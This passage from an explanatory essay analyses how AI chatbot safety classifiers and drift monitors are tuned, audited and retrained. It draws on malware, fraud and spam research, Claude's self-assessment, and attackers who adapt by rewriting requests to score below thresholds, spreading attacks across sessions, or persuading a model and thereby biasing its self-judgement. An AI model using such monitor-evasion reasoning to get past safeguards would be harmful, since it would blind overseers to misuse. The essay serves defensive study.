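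Monthly retraining helped much more, but it needed labels for about 72,000 apps. With labels for only the 1% of apps that each detector was least sure about, F1 was 0.71 for Drebin and 0.46 for MaMaDroid. That took about 30 labels a month, which seems well worth the effort. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

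A newer benchmark covers a much longer period. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because there were too few usable apps. They trained detectors on 2013 and tested them on later years. These are the results for LightGBM, a common decision-tree method, using features that it can read without running the app:

| Test years | F1 | AUROC |
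|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.916 | 0.984 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.403 | 0.823 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.357 | 0.840 |

F1 fell by more than half, but AUROC fell much less. The detector still ranked most malware above most harmless apps, so a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. It's hard to say how much, because F1 also depends on the share of malware in each year. The F1 scores also varied widely within each period, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.24, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular year.

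Frequent updates didn't solve the problem either. Kamol and colleagues tried two adaptation methods, and the better one retrained the detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The detector's score still fell from 95.9 in 2014 to 87.0 in 2016–2017 and 70.5 in 2018–2025.

Kamol and colleagues also compared each year's apps with those from 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware. This conflicts with Berlin's view that benign data are more stable. Harmless apps change whenever Android does, and a chatbot's benign users could change just as much when the product gains new features.

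Malware is an imperfect guide to chatbots. Some of the decline comes from malware writers trying to evade detection, so these figures probably overstate how quickly ordinary requests drift. But they are good evidence that a test with mixed dates can hide most of the decline.

### Re-tuning when something changes

A company could also re-tune when it detects a change instead of on a fixed schedule. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three policies for updating malware classifiers: never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm. Retraining only after an alarm was about as accurate as retraining on every batch, and it required fewer retrainings.

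The study makes both kinds of retraining look better than they would in practice. The researchers chose the classifiers' settings using the test data, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound on performance. Each retrained classifier was also trained on the first 30 malware samples in a batch and tested on the other 20. In walk-forward conditions, a company could only use the retrained classifier on the next batch, so the study doesn't measure how much performance drops when retraining lags by one window.

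Labels usually arrive late, so the alarm has to work without them. Leong tested one that uses only a safety classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from normal traffic, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at 0.2 is 30 percentage points. The alarm goes off when the largest gap exceeds a limit, which Leong set using 50 streams in which nothing changed.

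Leong ran the monitor on four classifiers and five types of change: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts that mix languages, long multi-turn texts, published jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with computer-generated suffixes. Each combination was run with 20 random seeds and two window lengths, for a total of 800 runs. Each run had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 changed ones.

In 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and stayed quiet in a paired run without one. The other 106 failed because it raised an alarm too early or in the paired run, but it never missed the change. The average delay was about 40 prompts with a window of 100 and 46 with a window of 200. The shorter window gave slightly more false alarms.

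The delay also varied with the combination of classifier and change. With a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, the alarm took about 24 prompts to detect the published jailbreaks, while with Llama Guard 3 it took 94 to detect the mixed-language prompts. Detection was faster for paraphrases than for computer-generated suffixes with DeBERTa, but slower with Llama Guard. An alarm tuned for one classifier may therefore work badly for another.

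These changes were much larger than a company would normally see. The harmful share of prompts rose from zero in the reference data to nearly all of the stream after the change. The alarm detects a change in the scores, which Leong clearly distinguishes from a loss of accuracy. Leong calls the published jailbreaks a "temporal" shift, but they entered the stream at a chosen point and not in date order, so the result doesn't measure how fast real traffic drifts.

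Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when changed prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but needed about 930 prompts. In a service where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a hundredfold increase would bring the harmful share to only 0.1%, which the monitor would almost certainly miss.

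In practice, then, the monitor would mostly react to changes in benign traffic, and it can react too readily. Leong built a more varied set of 3,768 low-scoring prompts, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and ran it through the DeBERTa classifier. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. A company would therefore need to calibrate both the monitor and the threshold on its own traffic, and update them as that traffic changes.

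Leong also tested whether the system could use conformal prediction to correct itself after an alarm. This method uses labelled examples to give each request a set of possible labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. When the requests change, the system can give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new requests, without new labels. It finds the weights by training a small model to distinguish old requests from new ones.

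This weighting step failed for three of the four classifiers because the small model separated old and new requests perfectly. It scored every old example as equally unlike the new traffic and gave them all the minimum weight, so the correction had almost no effect, and nothing warned the operator. The correction worked well only for DeBERTa, and only on two of the three types of change tested. Before the change, 91% of DeBERTa's sets contained the right label. After the change, the correction raised that share from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased prompts and from 82.5% to 98.5% on the published jailbreaks, but by only 2 percentage points on the computer-generated suffixes.

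Compressing the small model's data to 32 dimensions fixed much of the problem for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the published jailbreaks. For Llama Guard, the share rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the old examples were benign and all the new ones harmful, so this was an odd test of a method that assumes only the mix of requests has changed. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts to observed errors instead of using these weights, so it requires those errors to be known.

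### When no threshold will work

Because moving a threshold leaves the classifier's ranking as it was, re-tuning can only choose among worse trade-offs once that ranking gets worse.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, show an extreme case. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. To imitate an update to the model, they added noise to the embeddings without changing the classifiers. At a noise level of about 0.02, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the mistakes had confidence above 0.8, so a company that monitored confidence could easily have missed the collapse.

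With an AUROC of 0.50, a random harmful request outscores a random benign one half the time. If the scores carry no information, every threshold flags the same share of both groups. In a service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a threshold set at the 1% cap would flag about 100,000 benign requests and one harmful one. The re-tuning routine would still meet its false-positive target, with a ratio of 1.

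Less dramatic declines matter too. If benign and harmful scores have normal distributions with the same spread, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is:

detection rate = Z(√2 × Z⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

Here Z(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Z⁻¹ reverses it.

| AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.984 | 76% |
| 0.840 | 18% |
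| 0.500 | 1% |

The first two values are the LightGBM malware detector's in 2014 and in 2018–2025. Its real scores won't follow this model exactly, but a detector with a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.84 could still miss four in five malicious apps under a strict cap.

Shire and Kim tested real updates and found that a classifier's ranking barely changed. This is better evidence than the noise test by Sahoo and colleagues, who caution that real updates may behave differently. They describe their noise as a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds it separately to each of roughly 900 dimensions, so a level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 30 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update. It seems more sensible to run a stored set of labelled prompts through the new model first and retrain only if the ranking has got worse.

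Moving a classifier from test data to real use can hurt its performance more than an update. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, half from a forum about suicide and half from a general forum for teenagers. They tested it on other posts from those forums, on versions of those test posts reworded by a language model, and on 20,000 items from logs of real prompts and chatbot responses.

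| Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 96.0% | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| Reworded posts | 69.9% | 1.9% | 97.3% |
| Chatbot logs | 36.0% | 0.4% | 30.2% |
| Chatbot logs, after retraining | 93.3% | 0.1% | 82.2% |

The detector's main failure was in detection, which fell from 96% to 36%. The share of flags that were right, shown in the last column, also fell, from 98% to 30%, but the base rate explains that drop. About half the Reddit posts concerned self-harm, compared with roughly 0.4% of the logged items. At that lower rate, only about 20% of flags would have been right even if the detector had kept its original error rates.

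Monitoring the false-positive rate would not have revealed the drop in detection. The rate hardly moved when rewording alone cut detection by 26 percentage points, and it fell on the chatbot logs. A company that re-tuned to a cap of 1.8% would have lowered the threshold and caught some of the missed items, but the published rates aren't enough to calculate how many.

Zhang and Ren got detection back to 93% by retraining the detector with a new "neutral" category, using logged items it had wrongly flagged as the examples. The true improvement may be smaller, because the new training examples and the test items came from the same logs, and the paper doesn't describe keeping them apart. To discover the problem, Zhang and Ren needed five people to label the logged items independently, and kept only the items on which all five agreed.

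## Can the next window be scored when most outcomes are never labelled?

A trader can score any rule on public prices, but a safety team has no such record of outcomes. When the system blocks a request, nobody learns what the user would have done with an answer. When it allows one, any harm happens later and elsewhere, and the team seldom hears about it.

When harm is rare, the company can estimate the false-positive rate closely without labels. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, it can treat all its traffic as benign. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, the classifier flags about 10,095, of which 95 are harmful. Counting every flag as a mistake gives a false-positive rate of 0.101% instead of 0.100%. This method fails for more common harms. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, correct flags alone would use up nearly half of a 0.1% cap, and the routine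 would raise the threshold to remove them.

The detection rate has no such shortcut because it depends entirely on the rare harmful requests.

### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem of selective labels in 2017, using bail decisions as their main example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. Lenders have the same problem, because a bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020).

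The bank learns the outcome of every loan it makes, but a safety team usually doesn't learn the outcome of either allowed or blocked requests. The team does have the text, so a reviewer can read a blocked request and judge whether it broke the rules. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such human annotations as independent of the original decision. But the reviewer's verdict is only a proxy for harm, much as an arrest is a proxy for a crime. A block can also prevent evidence from appearing, since someone refused an answer about a poison may never send the follow-up message that shows they are writing a detective novel.

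The team also reintroduces selection bias when it chooses which requests to review. If it reads only flagged requests, it learns how many flags were wrong but nothing about misses. Statisticians often correct an uneven sample by weighting, so that if reviewers read 1 in 100 requests of some kind, each one counts as 100. Weighting cannot help if reviewers read none of the requests of a certain kind. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail in this setting, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

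*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact estimate. Every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled, and that chance must depend only on recorded information. Judges may break the second condition by acting on something they notice in court that isn't recorded. A threshold meets the second condition because the score alone determines the decision. But a team that reviews only flagged requests breaks the first, because unflagged requests have no chance of being labelled. The team can fix this by reviewing some unflagged requests at random.

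*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses another source of variation, the differences between decision-makers' rules. If several decision-makers see similar cases, one may label a case that another would have left unlabelled. A company could imitate this by randomly assigning some traffic to a lower threshold for human review, without changing what it blocks.

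### Labels that arrive late

Banks have long had to tune fraud detectors with labels that are incomplete and late. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the bank learns about other frauds when customers report them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues developed methods for these conditions. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a strategy that combines investigators' verdicts on recent alerts with older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive. It notes that the older labels aren't fully reliable, since customers rarely check their statements.

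Fraud labels can arrive days late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that a bank's system had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Anyone who tuned a detector on yesterday's transactions and assumed that unreported ones were genuine would therefore mislabel about 70% of the compromised cards and count some of the detector's best alarms as false positives. Waiting ten days would fix most of these errors, but every new threshold would then rest on data at least ten days old.

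*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses two classifiers to reduce this lag. One learns from alerts that investigators have just checked and the other from older transactions, and the system combines their scores. The paper also uses active learning, which means choosing the cases to check partly for what their labels would teach the classifier.

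Missing labels are a harder problem for AI companies than for card issuers. The owner of a stolen card may notice the charges, but someone who got a chatbot's help making a poison has no reason to report it. A victim may never know that a chatbot was involved, so waiting longer won't supply most of these labels.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes counting each case by the classifier's own calibrated probability until its label arrives. A request with a 2% chance of being harmful adds 0.02 to the harmful total and 0.98 to the benign total. On real data, this recovered the detection rate in some settings but only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of flags that are correct.

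The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are, and when harms are rare, even small errors in the probabilities can greatly distort it. In the running example, the classifier misses 5 harmful requests among the nearly 10 million it doesn't flag, or about 1 in 2 million. If it gave the unflagged requests an average probability of being harmful of 1 in 100,000, the company would estimate 100 misses instead of 5, and a detection rate of 49% instead of 95%.

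### Complaints and silence

A company that tunes its threshold on the feedback it can see will tend to loosen it, because people often complain when their harmless requests get blocked but keep quiet when their harmful ones get through. Fable 5's users were complaining about blocked harmless requests within a day of its launch.

We can see how much by using the earlier model, in which benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the company considers one miss as bad as 10,000 false positives. We assume that 2% of false positives lead to a complaint, while only 0.1% of misses are ever discovered. The table uses one false positive as its unit, so each miss counts as 10,000.

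| Errors used for tuning | Best threshold | False positives a day | Misses a day | Visible cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.27 | 117,000 | 23 | 2,570 | 349,000 |
| Visible errors only | 3.27 | 5,450 | 60 | 710 | 610,000 |

Tuning on visible errors cuts the visible cost by 72% and raises the true cost by 75%. In this model, the error in the threshold is:

excess threshold = ln(share of false positives reported / share of misses reported) / distance between the average scores

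In this example, that is ln(20) / 3, or about 1. The reporting rates are invented, but the threshold will be too high whenever false positives are more likely to be reported than misses. A miss that attracts bad publicity can push the threshold down for a while. After the reported bypass in June, Anthropic accepted more false positives to stop one technique.

A fixed cap gives some protection because complaints don't enter the threshold calculation, but complaints can still influence whether the company changes the cap.

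### How many harmful cases are enough?

To estimate a detection rate *d* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, a company needs roughly this many labelled harmful cases:

cases = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *e*²

Estimating a detection rate of 90% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 138 harmful requests. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a random audit of 10,000 requests would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, and about nine in ten such audits would contain none. To find 138, reviewers would have to read about 13.8 million requests. At one a minute, that would take about 115 years of full-time work.

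If an audit contains no harmful requests, the detection rate is zero divided by zero. Monitoring software often replaces this with 0% or 100%. Prati and de Faria warn that this creates an artificial jump on the dashboard, and they prefer to report no value. Under that rule, a company that audited 10,000 random requests per window would have no detection rate for most of its walk-forward record.

If a classifier catches all *n* harmful cases in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. A classifier that misses none of 300 harmful cases could therefore still have a miss rate of about 1%.

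Developers can get more cases by writing them. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons queries on synthetic data and reported a detection rate of 94.8% with no false positives. Such a test is useful for comparing two classifiers, but it can't measure the detection rate in next month's traffic. Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector, for instance, missed far more in chatbot logs than in its original test on Reddit posts. A small test can also miss false positives. With 300 benign queries, it could find none even if the true false positive rate were 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

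### Audits that oversample high scores

A company can find harmful requests much faster by reading more of the high-scoring ones. It divides the traffic into bands by score, samples some bands more heavily, and weights each result by the number of requests it represents. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 of the day's 10 million requests:

| Score band | Requests | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful requests found, on average | Weight of each |
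|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,095 | 95 | 2,000 | 19 | 5 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 4 | 6,000 | 0.24 | 17 |
| Everything lower | 9,889,905 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 4,945 |

The audit should find about 19 harmful requests instead of 0.1. It gives a decent estimate of the share of flags that are correct, and it might catch a cluster of misses just below the threshold. But the classifier has already caught almost all the harmful requests the audit finds.

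The reviewers would still know almost nothing about the lowest band. If they find nothing harmful in their 2,000 requests, the band could still contain up to about 15,000 harmful ones, at 95% confidence, and the detection rate could be below 1%. If they happened to find the one harmful request, its weight would add 4,945 to the estimated number of misses. To rule out even ten harmful requests in this band, they would have to read about a quarter of it, or 2.6 million requests.

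This limit matters most when a classifier fails badly, since a well-disguised request may get a very low score. Reviewers are more likely to find such requests if they use a second signal, such as a user's earlier flags or another model's verdict, to choose which low-scoring requests to check. They can still miss requests that the second signal doesn't pick out.

An audit at Anthropic had the same limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's review after it discovered the gap. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent in the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged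 chats, but how much it shows about the rest depends on how many Sonnet 5 missed, which staff couldn't learn by reading flagged chats.

Reviewers may also mislabel a request if they read it on its own. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes attacks spread over several interactions, each of which may look harmless. Auditors looking for such attacks have to sample whole accounts or long stretches of activity.

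### Using another classifier as the judge

People can read only a small share of conversations, so a company may use a stronger model to label them. Zhang and colleagues did this to test self-assessment, in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

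Claude has already processed the conversation, so little extra computing is needed. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra at less than 2% of the computing needed to run the model.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated high priority, compared with the 78% mentioned earlier for all potentially harmful ones. The higher figure is more reassuring because those are the cases a company most needs to catch. But both figures measure agreement with another classifier, so the true detection rate could be quite different.

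For example, suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are really harmful. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000. If the 220 it didn't flag are all harmful, it has caught only 180 of the 400, or 45%. If they are all harmless, it has caught all 400. Neither figure includes harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. If self-assessment correctly flags one of those, it counts as a false positive in the comparison.

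The two models may also make the same mistakes. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned self-assessment from examples labelled by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may share its blind spots. If both miss the same disguised request, their labels agree and the harm goes unrecorded. In a test of four model sizes, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm, or just better at imitating the stronger model's labels.

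Some of the evidence suggests real understanding. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, Claude still detected more than 80% of it. Since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed and that measuring agreement between classifiers could not have revealed. One investigation found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. That is a strong reason to use self-assessment, but 100,000 related cases from one customer may be less useful for estimating a detection rate than 138 independent ones.

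O'Shei (2026) warns, in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that a prompt that persuades Claude to help with something harmful may also affect Claude's judgement of the conversation afterwards. A small external classifier understands less of the context, but the prompt hasn't already persuaded it to cooperate. Companies probably need both assessments, and human labels for a random sample of the cases where the two disagree.

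### Conversations that the company can't read

An audit also requires access to the conversations. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for business customers because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts. Anthropic already kept conversations from consumer plans. Thirty days is long enough to compare related sessions, but usually too short for harm that comes to light months later, when the company may have deleted the text that a reviewer would need to label.

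Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, couldn't accept even 30 days. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November, lets them store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and create a "Safety Case" when they detect a possible threat. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses, that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train classifiers.

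*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. This should produce better labels in some cases, because a bank's security team, for example, can find out whether an employee had permission to test a system. But the reports cover only flagged activity, and a customer may be quicker to report a false alarm than to admit that an employee misused the model.

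OpenAI is taking a similar approach with Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying conversation (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Both systems can protect customers while giving the developer little data to check its own classifier.

Customers could supply some of the missing data by reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests and sending back only the totals. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers. If 100 of them each read 10,000 requests, and 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, they would find about ten harmful requests in total.

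## What happens when attackers react to the tuning?

Some people whose requests a safety classifier blocks will try again with a different request, and those attempts become part of the data for the next re-tuning. A test on past data leaves this reaction out. If a company replays last year's logs with a stricter threshold, it can count how many requests the threshold would have blocked, but the logs don't contain what the blocked users would have sent instead.

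### Competition in markets

Traders face a similar problem because others copy profitable rules and compete away the profits. McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured this effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 characteristics that 80 published studies had linked to later share returns. For each, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst, then compared the returns across three periods.

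| Period | Average monthly return | Decline from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from comparing each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages alone would give.

The first decline resembles the gap that a walk-forward test measures. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, because some traders probably knew about a predictor before a journal published it. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for the effect of publication. Returns after publication were also lower for predictors that were cheap to trade on, as one would expect if competition was the cause. The exact sizes are less certain, since a 2013 draft by McLean and Pontiff, which covered 82 characteristics,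 put the two declines at about 10% and 35%.

Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The same can happen with a threshold. A company might notice that hardly anyone asks its chatbot about nerve agents and relax the threshold for that topic. It could then receive many more such requests because the chatbot had started to answer them.

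So markets don't satisfy the assumption either, but competitors usually do less damage than attackers. Competitors each take some of the profit and stop when the rest no longer covers their costs and risks. The average predictor kept 42% of its original return after publication. That would fail the customary 50% pass mark for walk-forward efficiency, but it was still a profit.

Attackers look for the weakest point. Suppose a classifier covers 20 harmful topics, with equal traffic in each, and catches everything in 19 of them and nothing in the 20th. Its detection rate is 95%. If everyone who gets blocked moves to the 20th topic, the rate falls to zero, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed.

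An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but the detection rate per request is still a poor measure of how often a persistent attacker fails.

### Classification as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains by getting a spam message past the filter but loses something with each change it makes to the message, so it alters the message only if the gain exceeds the total loss. For example, a spammer won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

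The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that checks whether each message could be a disguised version of one the original filter would have caught. That filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate email.

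This recovery is impressive, but it relies on each side knowing the other's costs and on the adversary behaving as the filter expects. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek object that earlier work unrealistically assumed attackers had perfect knowledge of the classifier. They also show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to construct attacks, so keeping a threshold secret may only delay attackers. Showing users when they have been blocked makes it easier to probe a filter, which is why Anthropic made Fable 5's visible safeguard broader than the hidden one it replaced.

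Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods designed for drift don't solve this problem. Those methods allow the data to change over time, but they don't allow the change to depend on the classifier. Walk-forward re-optimisation has the same limitation.

When the researchers repeated the spam game for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers added words that the filter associated with legitimate email. Retraining removed that association, so the spammers switched to other words. In the following round, little spam contained the first set of words, so the retrained filter associated them with legitimate email again, and the spammers went back to them. A filter retrained on two rounds of data instead of one might have escaped this cycle.

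*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes a game in which a "jury" first announces a classifier and a "contestant" then changes their own features, at a cost, to get a better result. For example, a loan applicant might change how many credit lines they have open to get a better score from the bank's model. The jury has to choose the classifier that will work best after these changes.

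The same reasoning applies to the earlier model of a safety classifier, in which benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an attacker can lower a request's score by up to 1 before the answer stops being useful. With a threshold of 2.33, attackers whose requests score between 2.33 and 3.33 will rewrite them to score just under the threshold. The classifier then catches only the 37% of harmful requests that started above 3.33, compared with the 75% that the company's test on last month's data would have predicted.

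A company that expected this could set the threshold at 1.33, which would catch 75% of harmful requests even after the rewriting but also flag 9% of benign ones. The rewritten requests would cluster just below the threshold, so reviewers who checked that band might notice the problem.

The calculation is easy with one score and one threshold, but it can be intractable with many features. *Strategic Classification* proves that for general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, even if the jury knows the correct label for every person. This means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. No efficient algorithm can always find one unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, and computer scientists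 believe they are different.

A company can't expect to calculate the ideal response to its attackers, so it might reasonably re-tune, watch what they do, and re-tune again. Whether this works depends on how strongly the attackers react.

### Repeated re-tuning as a feedback loop

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

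Let *θ* stand for the parameters of a model and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once the model is in use. The usual response to changing data is to retrain on whatever has just appeared. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation:

next *θ* = the *θ* that gives the lowest average loss on *D*(current *θ*)

This is walk-forward re-optimisation with unlimited data and an in-sample window that contains only the latest round. The researchers prove that it settles down if:

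ε < γ / β

If the parameters move by 1, the data react by moving at most ε on average. A large γ means the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best value, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. When the condition holds, each round reduces the distance to a final resting point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε is half the limit, the distance at least halves each round.

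If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The outcome is then 1, and retraining changes the prediction back. The squared error is 1 in every round, the worst possible. Always predicting ½ would reduce the loss to ¼, but retraining never settles on that prediction. Six years later, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives no guarantee that repeated risk minimisation converges outside these conditions.

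Using more than one past round can help a little. Under a related set of conditions, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on the last two rounds guarantees convergence for values of ε up to a third larger than training on the latest round alone. With five rounds the advantage disappears, and with more than five the guarantee covers fewer cases than it does with only the latest round.

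Even if the routine settles, it may settle on bad parameters. A stable point is a set of parameters that the company has no reason to change, given the data those parameters produce. The routine doesn't account for the different data that other parameters would have produced. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which the only stable point is the worst choice available whenever ε is more than half of γ/β. If ε is also below γ/β, retraining is guaranteed to converge to that point.

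Perdomo and colleagues have a more reassuring result for weak reactions. If the loss also can't change too quickly as the data change, every stable point lies within a certain distance of the best parameters, and that limit shrinks in proportion to ε. A company whose users barely react can therefore retrain without much worry. Most benign users probably do barely react, but that is a poor description of determined attackers.

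### A pursuit in numbers

Suppose a company wants to catch 75% of harmful requests, so it re-tunes its threshold at the start of each window using labelled data from the previous one. Benign scores never change. Harmful scores start with an average of 3, but attackers learn what gets through and lower the average by 1 each window.

| Window | Threshold | Average harmful score, in-sample | Average harmful score, out-of-sample | Detection in-sample | Detection out-of-sample | False positives |
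|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 37% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 37% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 37% | 37% |

Each time the company re-tunes, it meets its target on old data but misses it on new data. By the third window, harmful and benign requests have the same average score, and the classifier flags 37% of each, which is no better than choosing requests at random. In the running example of 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, it would flag about 3.7 million benign requests and miss 63 harmful ones.

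The detection version of walk-forward efficiency is 37% divided by 75%, or about 0.5, in all three windows. Many traders would consider that close to a pass. The ratio is steady because the attackers move at a steady pace, and it does not reveal that the classifier has become useless.

A company that kept to a 1% cap on false positives would avoid the false alarms. Its threshold would stay at 2.33 because benign scores don't change, but detection would drop to 37% in the first window, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. By then no threshold would help, and the company would need a better classifier or another kind of safeguard.

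Re-tuning more often would improve detection if the attackers lower their average by 1 every four weeks whatever the company does. With re-tuning every two weeks, they would move only 0.5 between rounds, and out-of-sample detection would be 57% instead of 37%, though false positives would climb just as fast over the same period. If the attackers instead move in response to each new threshold, more frequent re-tuning may only make them adapt faster.

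The threshold and the attackers' average score can also stop moving. Suppose the attackers lower their average by 1 at first, and after that by half as much as the company lowers its threshold. The company's first cut of 1 leads them to drop by 0.5, its next cut of 0.5 leads them to drop by 0.25, and so on. Their average falls by 2 in total and stops at 1, while the threshold stops at 0.33. The company is in effect tracking the average harmful score, for which the limit γ/β is 1 if it uses squared error. Here ε is 0.5, which is below that limit, so the routine converges as the theorem predicts.

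At this resting point, the classifier catches 75% of harmful requests both in-sample and out-of-sample, so the efficiency is 1. The false-positive rate is 37%.

If the company had left its threshold at 2.33, the attackers would have made only their first move. The threshold would have had a false-positive rate of 1% and caught 37% of harmful requests. If each miss counts as 10,000 false positives, as before, the frozen threshold's errors add up to the equivalent of about 730,000 false positives a day, and those of the threshold that re-tuning settles on add up to almost 4 million. Re-tuning made the total more than five times worse, but the walk-forward record would have shown steady improvement as the routine converged.

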